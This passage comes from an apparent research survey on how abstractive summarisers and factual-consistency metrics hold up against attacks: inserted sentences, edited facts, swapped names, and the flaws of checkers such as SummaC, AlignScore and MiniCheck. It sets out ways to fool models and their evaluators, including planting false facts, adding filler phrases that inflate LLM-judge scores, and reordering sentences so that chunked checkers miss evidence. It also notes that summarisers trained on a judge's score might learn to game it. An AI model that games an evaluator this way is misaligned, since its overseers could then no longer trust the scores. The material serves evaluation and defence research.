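The next table gives the largest model's ROUGE-1 with 50% random sentences.

| Collection | Intact | With noise | After filtering | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 48.9 | 42.7 | 46.7 | 64% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 46.2 | 44.8 | 45.2 | 25% |
| SAMSum | 53.5 | 42.2 | 50.4 | 73% |
| Reddit TIFU | 27.5 | 21.5 | 26.4 | 82% |

On average across model sizes, the filter recovered more than half of the loss in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and noise type. Its worst results were on CNN/DailyMail articles with code added, where it lowered the smallest model's ROUGE-1 from 36.7 to 33.6.

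### Insertions that resemble the training data

The filter measures whether a sentence is unlike the training data, not whether it belongs in the document. It catches Python code in a BBC article, but it would probably do little against Fan and colleagues' insertions. CNN/DailyMail contains many sports articles, so a sentence about baseball looks like ordinary training data even in a political story. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, about 99% of sentences from the kind of news the summariser was trained on should pass. A fluent sentence on the same topic as the article would be even harder to catch.

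Ren and colleagues' results on whole documents support the same conclusion. They measured how well the original score separated BBC articles from other texts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was at least 0.997 for chats and forum posts but only 0.828 for CNN/DailyMail articles. A classifier trained to tell BBC articles from general web text achieved 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail, but it may have learned to recognise the BBC's style, which an attacker could copy.

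*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (Giorgi et al., 2022) gives some evidence on the effect of relevant-looking additions when a model summarises several documents. The study replaced the correct set of news articles with whatever a search program returned from a large collection. When the program returned as many articles as an average set contains, it found 74% of the relevant articles, 64% of its results were relevant, and the summariser PRIMERA lost 2.8 points of average ROUGE. When it returned as many as the largest set contains, it found 82% of the relevant articles, but only 22% of its results were relevant, and the loss grew to 7.4 points. The extra irrelevant articles apparently did more harm than the extra relevant ones did good. Part of the harm may have arisen because the summariser divided its input limit equally among the articles, so each addition shortened the others.

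Giorgi and colleagues also found that better summarisers lost more points. Without fine-tuning on these news sets, PRIMERA lost only 0.1 points when 64% of the articles were relevant, but its score had started eight points lower. A small fall in ROUGE is not by itself a sign of robustness, because a model that makes poor use of relevant documents has less to lose when it is given irrelevant ones.

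### Distracting text in long inputs

Recent studies of distracting text mostly test whether language models can answer questions from long inputs. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models one passage that contained the answer and filled the rest of the input with other passages. They varied the share of these other passages that were on the same topic as the question but didn't answer it. At 128,000 tokens, raising that share from 0 to 10% caused a disproportionate part of the total drop in performance, including 58% of it for one Qwen model on one question set.

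Their explanation is that the passages compete for a fixed amount of attention. If an on-topic passage has an attention score $g$ higher than an unrelated one, then in a long input the attention on the correct passage shrinks to roughly this fraction of its original value:

$$\frac{\alpha(p)}{\alpha(0)} \approx \frac{1}{1 + p\,(e^{g} - 1)}$$

With $g = 4$, making 10% of the passages on-topic leaves 16% of the original attention. Replacing the other 90% as well leaves 2%, so it does little further harm. The same curve explains why partial filtering helps little. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the input, and that accuracy recovered substantially only when nearly all the on-topic distractors were gone. Summaries may be less fragile because they usually draw on many sentences rather than a single passage.

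The length of an insertion alone can also reduce performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that adding 30,000 blank spaces reduced a Llama model's performance by up to 20%. A test of distracting text should therefore compare it with neutral padding of the same length, to separate the effect of content from the effect of length.

A summariser that receives a question along with the documents can use it to judge which text is irrelevant. *ACoRN: Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) tested models that summarise search results so that another model can answer a question, and found that irrelevant documents had only a minor effect on the more capable ones. It also found that when few of the five documents contained evidence, summarising those alone worked better than summarising all five. When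 a user just asks for a summary of a report, the model has no question to judge relevance by, so an inserted sentence only has to sound important to get into the summary.

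## Tests that target names, numbers and other facts

A wrong name or number can make a summary useless, but ROUGE counts it as one word among many. Several studies therefore test names and numbers directly. One method checks whether the decoder scores the right name above wrong ones, without changing the document. Others edit the document, either by changing a fact so that it conflicts with what the model learned in training, or by swapping only a person's name.

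### Offering the decoder a wrong name

*FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measures how easily a summariser confuses a fact with another from the same document. The test picks a name or number from a human reference summary and calls it the factual span $s$. The words before it in the summary form the factual prompt, and the other names and numbers in the document form a set of wrong alternatives, $A_s$. Given the unaltered document and the prompt, the model should assign the correct span a higher probability than any alternative.

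Suppose the reference summary is "court rejects appeal by mayor ruth cole" and the article also names the judge, Ann Price. The prompt is "court rejects appeal by mayor", the span is "ruth cole", and "ann price" is an alternative. The test compares the first token of each name, then the first two tokens, and so on:

$$d_t = \max_{s^a \in A_s} \; \max\big(p(s^a_{1:t}) - p(s_{1:t}), \; 0\big)$$

Here $p(s_{1:t})$ is the probability of the first $t$ tokens of the span, given the document and the prompt. The attack succeeds if $d_t$ is above zero at any step. The robustness score is the share of attacks that succeed, so a lower score is better.

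If the model gives "ruth" a probability of 0.30 and "ann" 0.35, the attack succeeds at once, even if the full correct name is more likely. For example, if "cole" follows "ruth" with a probability of 0.9 and "price" follows "ann" with a probability of 0.6, then "ruth cole" has a probability of 0.27 and "ann price" 0.21. Greedy decoding would still write "ann", but beam search could recover the correct name.

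This attack measures how close a model comes to mixing up facts in ordinary use. Nobody could use it against a deployed summariser, because it leaves the document unchanged and has the decoder continue from a human's words instead of its own. It may overcount, because an alternative only has to differ from the span to count as wrong. If the article elsewhere calls the mayor just "Cole", that correct name could be counted as an error.

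### How the robustness score relates to faithfulness

Wu and colleagues compared the score with human judgements of five summarisers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of summaries that annotators judged incorrect.

| Model | XSum attacks | XSum incorrect | CNN/DailyMail attacks | CNN/DailyMail incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 53.1 | 96.9 | 48.0 | 74.8 |
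| BERTSum | 40.1 | 83.7 | 33.4 | 27.2 |
| T5 | 37.3 | 82.0 | 37.5 | 26.7 |
| BART | 26.7 | 66.7 | 29.0 | 24.7 |
| PEGASUS | 22.4 | 60.7 | 28.3 | 13.3 |

The reported correlation of 0.57 pools the two collections. Within each collection the correlation is much higher, at 0.99 for XSum and 0.94 for CNN/DailyMail, though each figure comes from only five models. The score is a poor guide across collections. BART failed the test about as often on both, yet far more of its XSum summaries were incorrect. This is probably because every wrong alternative comes from the document, so the test can't detect extrinsic errors, which are common on XSum.

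Even the close agreement within XSum may only reflect overall model quality, since ROUGE-L ranks the five models in the same order. The human judgements also came from three separate annotation projects, which may have applied different standards.

Four of the five models confused numbers more often than names on XSum, but all five confused numbers less often than names on CNN/DailyMail. Wu and colleagues explain that XSum summaries require a model to understand and rewrite numbers instead of copying them. Another possible reason is that the number in an XSum reference summary may be missing from the article.

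### Training against wrong alternatives

FRSUM is also the name of a training method based on this test. It adds a penalty whenever a wrong alternative's log-probability comes within a set margin of the correct span's. This is a hinge loss like Seq2Sick's, but FRSUM uses it to make the correct output more robust.

While calculating the penalty, the method also disturbs the encoder's vectors $h$ in the direction that makes the correct span less probable:

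$$\hat{h} = h + \tau \, \frac{\nabla_h l_s}{\lVert \nabla_h l_s \rVert}$$

where $l_s$ is the span's negative log-probability. The step size $\tau$ grows during training to a maximum of 0.5, so the task gradually becomes harder.

Two annotators counted the errors in 100 summaries from each collection. The training targets mainly wrong names and numbers taken from the article. These errors fell from 27.5 to 14 for T5 on CNN/DailyMail, and by about 18% on XSum. Errors involving names from outside the article were as common as before on XSum (35 before training and 35.5 after), as expected, because the method only uses alternatives from inside the article. ROUGE scores hardly changed.

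It is less clear why the method works. The success rate of attacks on T5 fell only from 37.5% to 36.4% on CNN/DailyMail, although the annotators found half as many targeted errors. The sample may have exaggerated the gain, or the training may help in a way that the robustness score doesn't measure. On FactCC, an automatic faithfulness metric, T5 scored 76.4 with both the penalty and the disturbance, compared with 75.3 after ordinary training. Removing either one lowered the score below that baseline, to 74.3 without the penalty and 74.0 without the disturbance.

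### Changing a fact in the document

An attacker might change a fact in an article, such as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, from the correct 1932 to 1952. Researchers then can no longer judge the model's output against the original summary, and they have to distinguish several outcomes.

| Year in the summary | Faithful to the edited article? | True? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Yes | No | The summariser repeated the planted falsehood |
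| 1932 | No | Yes | The summariser probably used its memory |
| 1942 | No | No | The summariser introduced an error itself |

Whether 1932 is a good answer depends on the reader. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), medical experts said that a summary should not repeat wrong information from its source. But a fact-checker needs to know that the article contains a false date, which a silent correction hides.

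Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested this conflict by replacing one name throughout an article and its reference summary. In a report on a Canadian woman arrested in Turkey, they changed "Turkey" to "Portballintrae", a village in Northern Ireland. BART still wrote that she had been charged with insulting the president of Turkey. This is unfaithful to the edited text, but the article still named President Erdogan and the town of Kars, so a well-informed reader might have drawn the same conclusion.

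Song and colleagues also changed "London" to "Cherry Island" in a report on the sale of a shopping centre in Barking. BART's summary placed the centre in Londonderry, which is wrong for both the original and the edited article. The researchers suspect that the article's references to the UK and Northern Ireland caused the error.

Their main score is the difference between the probability of the original name, given the original article, and the probability of the new name, given the edited one:

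$$M_{CL} = P(e_o \mid D_o, S_{o,<t}) - P(e_c \mid D_c, S_{c,<t})$$

Here $e_o$ and $e_c$ are the first tokens of the original and replacement names, $D_o$ and $D_c$ are the original and edited articles, and the $S$ terms are the reference summary's words before the name. If "Turkey" has a probability of 0.9 with the original article and "Portballintrae" has a probability of 0.2 with the edited one, the score is 0.7. A score of zero means the model gives each name the same probability with its own version of the article.

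One test replaced names that PEGASUS, before fine-tuning, could guess from the beginning of the reference summary without seeing the article. The fine-tuned model scored 0.55 to 0.63 on XSum and 0.24 to 0.30 on CNN/DailyMail. Scores were higher when the replacements were less plausible. The lower CNN/DailyMail scores make sense because those summaries copy more from the article.

Another version of the test gave higher scores, up to 0.74 on XSum, but the result is partly circular because that version included only cases where PEGASUS had already shown a large drop before fine-tuning. Both versions use a selected minority of articles, so they don't show how often memory overrides what an ordinary document says.

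The scores may also partly reflect the difficulty of writing an unlikely name. Song and colleagues found that BART still scored about 0.69 to 0.70 on XSum articles selected using PEGASUS's memory, compared with 0.75 to 0.76 on articles selected using BART's own memory. Part of the effect therefore depends on what a particular model has learned. The rest could come from knowledge that the two models share or from how unlikely the new names are.

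### Teaching a summariser to follow the source

A summariser can become more faithful on ordinary articles without getting better at following edited ones. Song and colleagues tested CLIFF, a method that trains models to distinguish correct summaries from incorrect ones. It slightly improved PEGASUS's faithfulness on intact XSum articles but barely changed its score on edited ones (0.727 against 0.734). Removing training examples whose summaries named something missing from the article helped more, but lowered ROUGE-L by about 1.5 points.

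Adding edited articles with matching summaries to the training data had a much larger effect. When the added examples equalled 10% of the original training set, PEGASUS's score fell to 0.132 and BART's fell from 0.752 to 0.113. Faithfulness on unedited articles stayed about the same as with CLIFF alone. The retrained BART's summary correctly gave Portballintrae as the place of the arrest.

This training makes a summariser more faithful, but also more likely to repeat a planted falsehood. DASum is trained to do almost the opposite, writing the original summary even when a word in the document has changed. To benefit from both kinds of training, a summariser would have to distinguish an accidental or irrelevant change from a new fact.

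There is less evidence about edited numbers. Song and colleagues left them out because the same number can appear in a summary in several forms, such as "15:00" and "3:00 PM". In one example, *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes "three quarters" of primary schools to "two thirds" in the source, keeps the summary fixed, and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. The method is meant to detect omissions, but it might also help identify numbers the model recalls from memory, since changing the source should affect their probability less.

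### Memory and source in newer language models

Song and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, using QuestEval to measure how much faithfulness fell after the edits. On XSum, GPT-3.5's score fell by 1.4 to 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 to 2.6 for an ordinary PEGASUS summariser. They conclude that larger models follow the source better, although not perfectly. But the CNN/DailyMail results don't support that conclusion, because GPT-3.5 lost 0.9 to 1.8 points there and PEGASUS only 0.4 to 0.5.

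More recent studies of this conflict mostly use questions instead of summaries. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that language models often relied only on what they had learned in training when a reasoning problem required them to combine it with new information. Simple fine-tuning did not reliably fix this and often damaged the models' stored knowledge. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites similar evidence that even leading models struggled when the supplied text contradicted known facts.

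Some earlier tests compared invented documents with unrelated factual ones, so the invented documents might have been harder only because they were written differently. *MemoReason* (2026) addresses this by building each factual document and its fictitious partner from the same template, which keeps the structure and the logic of the questions the same. A similar design would be useful for summaries, though the results on questions may not carry over directly, because a summariser can avoid a conflict by leaving the fact out.

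Language models also introduce errors when nobody has edited the document. In an example from *LEMON* (2026), a study of ways to monitor such failures, an article says that the musician B.B. King "has 30 Grammy nominations" and Mistral-Nemo calls him "a 15-time Grammy winner". A judge model marked this as a contradiction. But nominations and wins are different, and King did win 15 Grammys, so Mistral-Nemo probably added a true fact from memory. A researcher who had changed "30" to "40" and then found "15" in the summary could easily have blamed the edit. Comparing the result with a summary of the intact article would prevent this mistake.

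With several documents, the summariser may also have to choose between conflicting sources. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) creates deceptive sources by having a language model write a convincing passage around a false premise and adjust dates, numbers or names to support it. If one source gives a false date and another gives the correct one, a summary that states only one date can't agree with both, and faithfulness to the sources isn't enough to determine which date it should give.

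### Swapping a person's name

A name can change a summary even when the article states every relevant fact clearly. In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (2023), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues replaced each person's name in the introductions of Wikipedia biographies with one from another country. They left the stated nationality unchanged, so only the name should change in a correct summary.

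One test took a biography of the French sprinter Antoine Richard and changed his name to Naoki Tsukahara. The text still said that he was from France and had won French titles, but BART's summary said that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother", none of which was in the text.

BART gave the nationality associated with the new name in 12.87% of its summaries. The rate was 27.10% for Asian names, 13.08% for European names, 3.66% for African names and 2.83% for names from the Americas. European names caused more errors in Asian or African biographies (21%) than in American or European ones (6%). PEGASUS made far fewer errors (4.57% for Asian names), probably because it copied longer passages from the text.

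Since the names belonged to real people with Wikipedia pages, the model might have remembered the individuals. Ladhak and colleagues therefore repeated the test with names from another source. The error rates were 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, but only 4% for German names and 2% for French ones. This suggests that the model had learned to associate types of names with countries.

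They also had the models complete sentences such as "[Name] is a citizen of …" before fine-tuning. The more accurately a model identified a country's names, the more errors those names generally caused in summaries, with a correlation of about 0.8. Training only small added modules, called adapters, instead of all of BART cut the overall error rate to 6.71% but lowered ROUGE-L by 1.3 points. The pattern across countries stayed the same. *Bias in News Summarization* (2023) found that summaries with gender bias also often contained hallucinations.

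### AdvSumm's gains and costs

*AdvSumm* uses the same name-swapping test to evaluate its training method. Its disturbance makes the whole reference summary less probable, whereas FRSUM's targets one name or number. A single step produces it:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the encoder's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the disturbance. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so every number in $e$ with a non-zero gradient moves by the same amount.

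The next table compares this method with ordinary training and with back-translation, which adds training articles that a program has translated into German and back. The error rates are percentages, and ROUGE-1 is measured on intact XSum articles.

| Model and training | ROUGE-1 | Errors, Asian names | Errors, European names | Errors, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 43.45 | 13.41 | 7.55 | 5.61 |
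| BART, back-translation | 41.91 | 8.69 | 4.75 | 3.96 |
| BART, *AdvSumm* | 40.02 | 4.42 | 1.96 | 1.76 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 39.99 | 2.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Flan-T5, *AdvSumm* | 37.86 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

AdvSumm removed about two thirds of BART's nationality errors but lowered the model's ROUGE-1 score by 3.4 points. With Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, it lowered the score by 2.1 points and had almost no benefit, because the model already made few errors after ordinary training.

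BART's starting rate is also much lower here than in Ladhak and colleagues' experiment (5.61% against 12.87%), although both studies fine-tuned BART on XSum and used the same biographies. This difference is larger than the improvement from AdvSumm, so details of training or decoding may matter as much as the defence. It would be better to test AdvSumm and adapters on the same version of BART. AdvSumm might also make BART copy more from the source text, which would reduce nationality errors without removing the association between names and countries. Measuring the length of copied passages, as Ladhak and colleagues did, would test this.

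Disturbances quickly become harmful as their strength, $\epsilon$, increases. On a collection of political news, an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 lowered Flan-T5's ROUGE-1 from 44.81 to 41.07, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 lowered it to 14.52.

AdvSumm training also does not prevent other factual errors. In summarising a news report of a church shooting in Texas, a model trained with AdvSumm correctly wrote that a gunman had killed two people, but added that he had wounded three others, who do not appear in the report.

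## Metrics that detect factual errors, and tests of those metrics

A factual consistency metric estimates how much of a summary the source document supports. Unlike ROUGE, it needs no human-written reference summary, so researchers can use it on any document they attack.

Suppose an article begins "The court on Tuesday rejected an appeal by the mayor, Ruth Cole" and continues "Judge Ann Price said the appeal had come too late". A summariser swaps the names and writes "court rejects appeal by mayor ann price". Such errors are common. In *CLIFF* (2021), which introduced the training method that Song and colleagues later tested, over 55% of the intrinsic errors annotators found contained names.

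### Entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The article entails "court rejects appeal by mayor ruth cole" but not the version with the judge's name. Natural language inference (NLI) models are trained to detect entailment, usually on pairs of short sentences.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) built FactCC, which takes a whole article and one summary sentence and classifies the sentence as consistent or inconsistent with the article. No large collection of labelled errors existed, so they made one from news articles. For correct examples, they used single sentences from the articles and versions of them machine-translated into another language and back. They made incorrect examples by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding or removing "not". Each replacement name came from the same article, as "ann price" did in the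 example summary, so FactCC's training should prepare it well for this error.

FactCC had a class-balanced accuracy of 74.15% on 503 sentences from real summaries, compared with about 52% for the same model trained on existing NLI or fact-checking data. But its training sentences stay close to the article's wording. According to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022), FactCC can't correctly classify highly abstractive summaries.

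Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that NLI models had done badly on summaries because they were trained on sentence pairs but had to judge whole documents. SummaC splits the article and summary into sentences, scores every article-summary sentence pair for entailment and combines the scores. The example summary might score 0.05 against the article's first sentence and 0.02 against the second, indicating that neither supports it. With the right name, it might score 0.95 against the first. The best version of SummaC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six collections, five percentage points above earlier work.

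Kryściński and colleagues had already objected to checking summary sentences against individual article sentences, because a summary sentence can combine facts from several parts of the article. If the article introduced Ruth Cole in one sentence and reported "the mayor's" appeal in the next, neither sentence alone would entail the correct summary.

AlignScore uses longer pieces of the source. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, AlignScore cuts the document into chunks $d_k$ of about 350 tokens and scores each of the $m$ summary sentences $s_j$ against every chunk. It then averages the best score for each sentence:

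$$\text{AlignScore} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{k} \; p(\text{aligned} \mid d_k, s_j)$$

The average can hide a swapped name. If the example sentence scores 0.10 and three correct sentences score 0.95 each, the summary gets 0.74.

### Questions and answers

*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces QAGS, a metric that checks whether the summary and the source give the same answers to the same questions. QAGS picks out names in the summary and generates questions about them, such as "Which mayor's appeal did the court reject?" A question-answering model then finds "ann price" in the summary and "Ruth Cole" in the article. The mismatch lowers the score and shows which words are wrong.

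QAGS can't detect omissions because it generates every question from the summary. "Court rejects appeal" would pass, although it leaves out whose appeal it was. QuestEval also generates questions from the source and checks whether the summary answers them, so it is one of the few metrics here that could detect an omission attack. *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains that a separate component weights each of these questions by importance, so leaving out the judge should lower the score less than leaving out the mayor. The score also uses the model's confidence that the summary answers the question at all, so a summary with the wrong name might still get some credit.

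### Trained checkers and language-model judges

A language model can do the whole check when prompted with the source, the summary and a request for a score. This is flexible but expensive for studies with thousands of summaries, so researchers have also trained small models to do it.

*MiniCheck* (2024) trains a checker with 770 million parameters on examples that GPT-4 helped to write. One method starts by splitting a claim into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. It then writes a document that includes all these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produces a second document that probably no longer supports the claim. Because the claim stays the same, the checker can't learn to recognise errors from the claim's wording, as it could with FactCC's swaps. Another method starts with real documents and removes their sentences one at a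 time.

The example summary contains at least three facts: the court rejected an appeal, the appeal was the mayor's, and the mayor is Ann Price. MiniCheck is trained to check all of them without listing them, and it should reject the sentence because of the third. In its developers' tests, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, combine two of them with a general language model. The decision models read every claim, and the general model joins in unless both confidently find the claim supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree. (Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore.)

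### Agreement with human labels

Researchers test these metrics on summaries that people have labelled for factual errors. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators sort errors in CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries by type, then measured how well each metric's scores correlated with the human judgements. TRUE (2022) combined human labels from several text-generation tasks, and AggreFact combined labels for news summaries. LLM-AggreFact, now the standard leaderboard, combines eleven datasets, most of which contain text from recent language models.

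The leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and the second is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because most claims are supported. In the CNN/DailyMail part of the test set, 501 of 558 summaries are supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 90% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

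The best average on the leaderboard was 79.45% on 15 November 2026. GauntletScore's result of 79.51% is effectively a tie, since its 95% interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%. Hobbs and Hinson's comparison includes these scores:

| Checker | Average of 11 collections | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.51 | 76.45 | 74.95 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 |
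| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 |

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives almost the same average for Jev, 78.6%. GauntletScore's figures come only from its makers, although they released its predictions so others can check the scoring.

The CNN/DailyMail column matters most for attack studies because it involves checking a summary of several sentences against a full article. The six published systems with the highest averages score only about 64% to 68% on it. GauntletScore does better by checking the summary one sentence at a time, but it detected only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of its decision models detected 21 on its own. Because this collection has so few unsupported summaries, GauntletScore's 95% interval is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%.

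*FaithBench* (2024) is a harder test. It uses articles for which existing detectors often disagreed about the summaries, and the twelve detectors it tested had balanced accuracies of 44.9% to 57.7%, close to chance. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) used a different prompting method and reached 84.0% on FaithBench with OpenAI's o3-mini. The prompting method seems to matter a great deal, since GPT-4o scored 56.3% in the original test and 79.5% with the new prompts.

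Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) rechecked a sample of AggreFact's CNN/DailyMail summaries, 47 with each label. After correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases, it had 62 with one label and 21 with the other. The XSum labels changed much less. A checker whose verdict differs from AggreFact's label on a CNN/DailyMail summary may therefore be right, which makes the low scores in that column harder to interpret.

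### Checkers with equal scores make different errors

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model. The two models had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%). Yet in 5 of 14 collections, fewer than half of the claims that at least one model flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. Two researchers looking for examples of successful attacks could therefore end up with largely different sets if each used a different model.

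The checkers also misjudged how often summarisers made errors. On summaries of broadcast interviews, the study's five checkers had balanced accuracies of 68% to 72%, but some reported too few unsupported claims and others too many. Across eight collections, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether two systems' error rates differed significantly for 26% of pairs. In each case it either missed a significant difference or reported one that the human labels didn't support. It never reversed the direction of a significant difference.

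### Errors in copied text and correct paraphrases

Checkers rely partly on how many words the summary shares with the source. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that occur in the document. Among claims with high overlap, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported ones. They also wrongly rejected many supported claims with low overlap. They tend to miss errors like "court rejects appeal by mayor ann price" and to reject correct summaries like "mayor loses challenge before judges".

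Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested the same weakness by training a small classifier on surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and correct, and hard if the classifier was confident and wrong. All six metrics in their study did worse on the hard summaries, and QuestEval and SummaC did much worse even on those of medium difficulty. Summaries that people had mislabelled would also tend to count as hard, so labelling errors may explain part of the drop.

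They then compared two kinds of edit to summaries with known errors. People had corrected the errors with as few changes as possible, and GPT-4 had separately reworded the summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric's score should rise after the corrections and stay the same after the rewording. Neither QuestEval's nor SummaC's scores rose meaningfully after the corrections, and SummaC's also changed after the rewording. A prompted language model, GPT-4o mini, was the most reliable. It rated the corrected summaries higher, and harmless changes had little effect on its ratings.

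QuestEval's failure weakens some results from attack studies. Chen and colleagues used its scores as evidence that DASum stays factual under attack, and Song and colleagues used them to compare how closely GPT-3.5 and PEGASUS follow edited articles. Song and colleagues found differences of only a point or two, which are too small to rely on with a metric whose scores barely change after real corrections.

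Ramprasad and Wallace found that copying a random sentence from the source into a summary with an error also raised most metrics' scores by about as much as correcting the error did, or more. If an attack makes a summariser copy more of the document, the summariser's average score could therefore improve while its errors remain.

### Harmless edits to long summaries

Researchers studying attacks often work with long documents, where the evidence for one summary sentence may be scattered. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics on human-written summaries of court judgments and science fiction stories, and on long answers drawn from scientific papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways that should have left it just as faithful.

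The table gives average scores for summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. UniEval is a trained model that evaluates text by answering yes-or-no questions.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
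| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing cut AlignScore by 0.14, or more than a quarter. If an attack on a legal summariser lowered AlignScore by the same amount, the new summaries might contain more errors or just be worded differently. MiniCheck's scores changed much less, except on negated summaries.

The negated summaries were supposed to express the same facts through double negatives, but many probably changed the meaning. An NLI model flagged contradictions in 54% to 68% of their sentences across the three collections, compared with at most about 5% for the other edits. In one example, the original says that reliable performance across different fluid flows "remains unsolved", while the edited version says that ensuring unreliable performance "remains solved". A lower MiniCheck score is correct for changes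 like that. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often penalised valid negations too, so the weakness is real, but the fall in MiniCheck's score from 0.84 to 0.40 exaggerates it.

A low score on its own also means little. Before any edits, the human-written story summaries averaged only 0.18 on AlignScore, and the scientific answers averaged 0.21. Mujahid and colleagues compared each sentence with a few retrieved passages, which may not contain all the evidence for a general claim. On the judgments and stories, metrics gave lower scores to sentences that resembled many parts of the source.

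Splitting a document into chunks causes a similar problem. Godbole and Jia ran the same MiniCheck model on full documents and on 500-token chunks. When the words matching a claim no longer fit in one chunk, the model's verdict changed to unsupported more than 10% of the time in 8 of 11 datasets. An attacker might therefore lower an unchanged summary's score by reordering the document's sentences so that the supporting evidence falls in different chunks.

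### Filler phrases and prior knowledge

Some metrics give higher scores to summaries that contain certain phrases with no factual content. Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases common in high-scoring summaries, and also wrote one stating that the summary was accurate. Adding either kind to the end of a summary raised its scores on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting an error. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for the false claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual pass mark of 0.5.

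GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to these phrases, but other phrases can raise the scores that language-model judges give. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) used an automated search to find phrases of one to four words that do this when added to the text being assessed. Each phrase is meant to work on any summary, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the document is about. Training a summariser to maximise a judge's score might accidentally teach it to produce such phrases.

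Judges can also rely on memorised facts instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini real Wikipedia articles and versions altered to include a false fact. With a real article, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. With an altered article, it did so in 3.1% of cases, giving the higher score to a true statement that the article didn't support. The rate is still low, but the error affects studies that plant false facts. If an article gives 1952 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a judge could mark a faithful summary as wrong and one that corrects the date as right.

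### Separating the summariser's errors from the metric's

An attack can change a metric's score without making the summary worse. If the attacker writes part of the article in homoglyphs, the metric's tokeniser may break up the altered words just as the summariser's does, and the metric may then fail to match a correct summary to the evidence in the article. The drop in score would then look like damage to the summariser.

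Researchers can separate these effects by scoring both summaries against both versions of the article. The numbers here are invented:

| | Against the original article | Against the edited article |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the original | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Summary of the edited article | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If each summary is scored only against the article it was written from, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.50. But in the top row, the score of the same original summary falls by 0.25 when the edited article replaces the original, so that part of the fall must come from the edit's effect on the metric. Against the original article, the new summary scores only 0.05 lower than the original summary. Even this difference could come from a change of wording, so the researcher should also paraphrase some of the original summaries and measure how much their scores change.

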